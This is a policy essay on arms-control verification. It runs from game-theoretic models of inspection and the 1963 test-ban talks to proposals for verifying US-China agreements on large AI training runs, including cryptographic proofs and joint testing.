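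A follow-up inspection would help with both problems. Suppose it confirmed 90% of real cases of cheating and wrongly implicated 5% of honest states, the rates the IAEA aims for when it wants high assurance. If members raced only after both an alarm and a failed inspection, the false-alarm rate would be 0.05% and the detection rate 9%. A 13-month race would then deter cheating, and the agreement would be worth 149 points instead of 139. A government that put the chance of cheating at 10% before the alarm would put it at 95% after the failed inspection. Members could also forgive states that passed the inspection, which would weaken deterrence only slightly because cheaters would rarely pass.

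The follow-up works only if the suspect lets the inspectors in, and a refusal is hard to interpret. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 war, and American officials thought it was still hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. They argue that Iraq obstructed the inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

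### When monitoring also exposes

Iraq's fear illustrates a more general problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to convince the other side that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would gain by leaving the agreement and using the information in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds and τ the chance that monitoring reveals work that hasn't yet succeeded. (Here τ is a probability and not the waiting time it stood for earlier.) The agreement creates a surplus S. A state that has finished arming is better off by G than one facing punishment, and each period of secret work costs k. The agreement can deter cheating if

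δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the partner withdraws its concessions if it detects the work or sees the finished weapon. The right side is the expected gain. Suppose S is 10 points, G is 30, k is 0.5 and δ is 0.98. If secret work has a 5% chance of success each month, monitors need a 5% chance of detecting it. They need a 17% chance if the chance of success is 10%, and a 44% chance if it is 20%. Monitoring must therefore be much more intrusive when progress towards a breakout is faster.

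Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by making monitoring so thorough that secret arming would be no better than arming openly. But some of what inspectors see will be useful in a conflict. In the running example, with a 1% false-alarm rate, inspectors need a detection rate of at least 4.04%, and the agreement is then worth 67 points more than a race. Suppose each percentage point of detection also gave the monitoring state secrets worth 10 points if it left the agreement. The secrets would be worth about 40 points, less than the 67 it would lose by leaving, so it would stay. If each percentage point gave it secrets worth 20 points, they would be worth about 81, and it would leave. Raising the detection rate would give it even more secrets, so no level of monitoring would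 work.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed militarily weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would expose weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement limited only large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The two sides agreed to the 1987 missile treaty only when they came to see inspections as less dangerous.

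Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because states refuse the inspections that would reassure those hawks. In a 2026 book, however, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that once relied on informal understandings may then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge. States that expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

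### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit some suspicious sites, which would also give them a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026) uses this episode in *Proving the Negative* to show that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the result of technical calculations.

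The running example shows why calculation alone could not have settled the matter. Without false alarms, deterrence in the example requires about a 22% chance of detection a year. If one suspicious tremor in a year were a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would be enough for up to 13 suspicious tremors, and seven for up to 31. The number of visits needed depends on the number of suspicious tremors and on the stakes, and the two governments could disagree about both.

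Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Such an agreement would provide warning without limiting capability. He thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to last, because a leading country that expected a decisive advantage would have no reason to give warning.

He expects verification problems to reinforce one another. A training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military work at the same time. Inspectors checking the size of a run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. The inspected state would fear this and restrict access, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which would require more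 access. Better AI analysis could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data. A state would also have to consider what its rival might infer from stored records years later.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) identifies three questions to ask about any new monitoring technology: how much it helps a state watch others without their cooperation, how far the monitoring state can show that it controls what it collects, and whether the technology makes concealment easier. Daley turns the second question into a design requirement he calls *filterability*, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it remains conjecture whether this is possible for AI computing against a hostile government.

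### Can cryptography protect the secrets?

Some researchers are more optimistic. A Lawfare contributor describes techniques that let one state run an agreed program on its private data and show another state only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University similarly claims in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

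One proposed design would record the data entering and leaving groups of AI servers and send the other side only a digital fingerprint of it. The other side could later choose fingerprints at random, and the inspected state would have to supply the matching data to a sealed system at its own site. The system would return a short verdict, and the data would never leave the building. Each government would use its own trusted devices and compare their results, because rivals have found it very hard to build complex electronics that both can trust. Every verdict would still leak a little information, so the parties would need to limit the number of faults they accepted before investigating.

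The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that some Nvidia chips already allow such proofs for less sensitive work on a limited scale. For highly sensitive computing, states would need to invest heavily in data centre security and verification equipment. Cryptography also can't reveal an undeclared data centre. It would mainly reduce the secrets exposed at known sites, which could make governments more willing to open those sites.

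### What might both sides accept?

Public positions in Washington and Beijing differ. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said of China in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said China had already rejected a slowdown. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

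The two countries also differ on access to AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories while models are in training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an outside evaluator a continuing role during development, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Amodei's proposal is not law either. A foreign inspector would be asking for more access than either government now requires laboratories to give domestic independent evaluators.

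In late November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They start from claims that can be checked, because a general promise about safety can't be verified. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies concerned. The paper is evidence that specialists from both sides can agree on an agenda, but it doesn't commit either government to opening a data centre to inspectors.

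Daley would also begin with joint testing, before either government settles on a negotiating position. Laboratories, chip makers and intelligence agencies could measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. He would have a jointly trusted panel examine possible ways of cheating, so that opponents couldn't raise an untested one whenever agreement was near. The parties would agree on the consequences beforehand, starting with closer inspection or the loss of market access. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.
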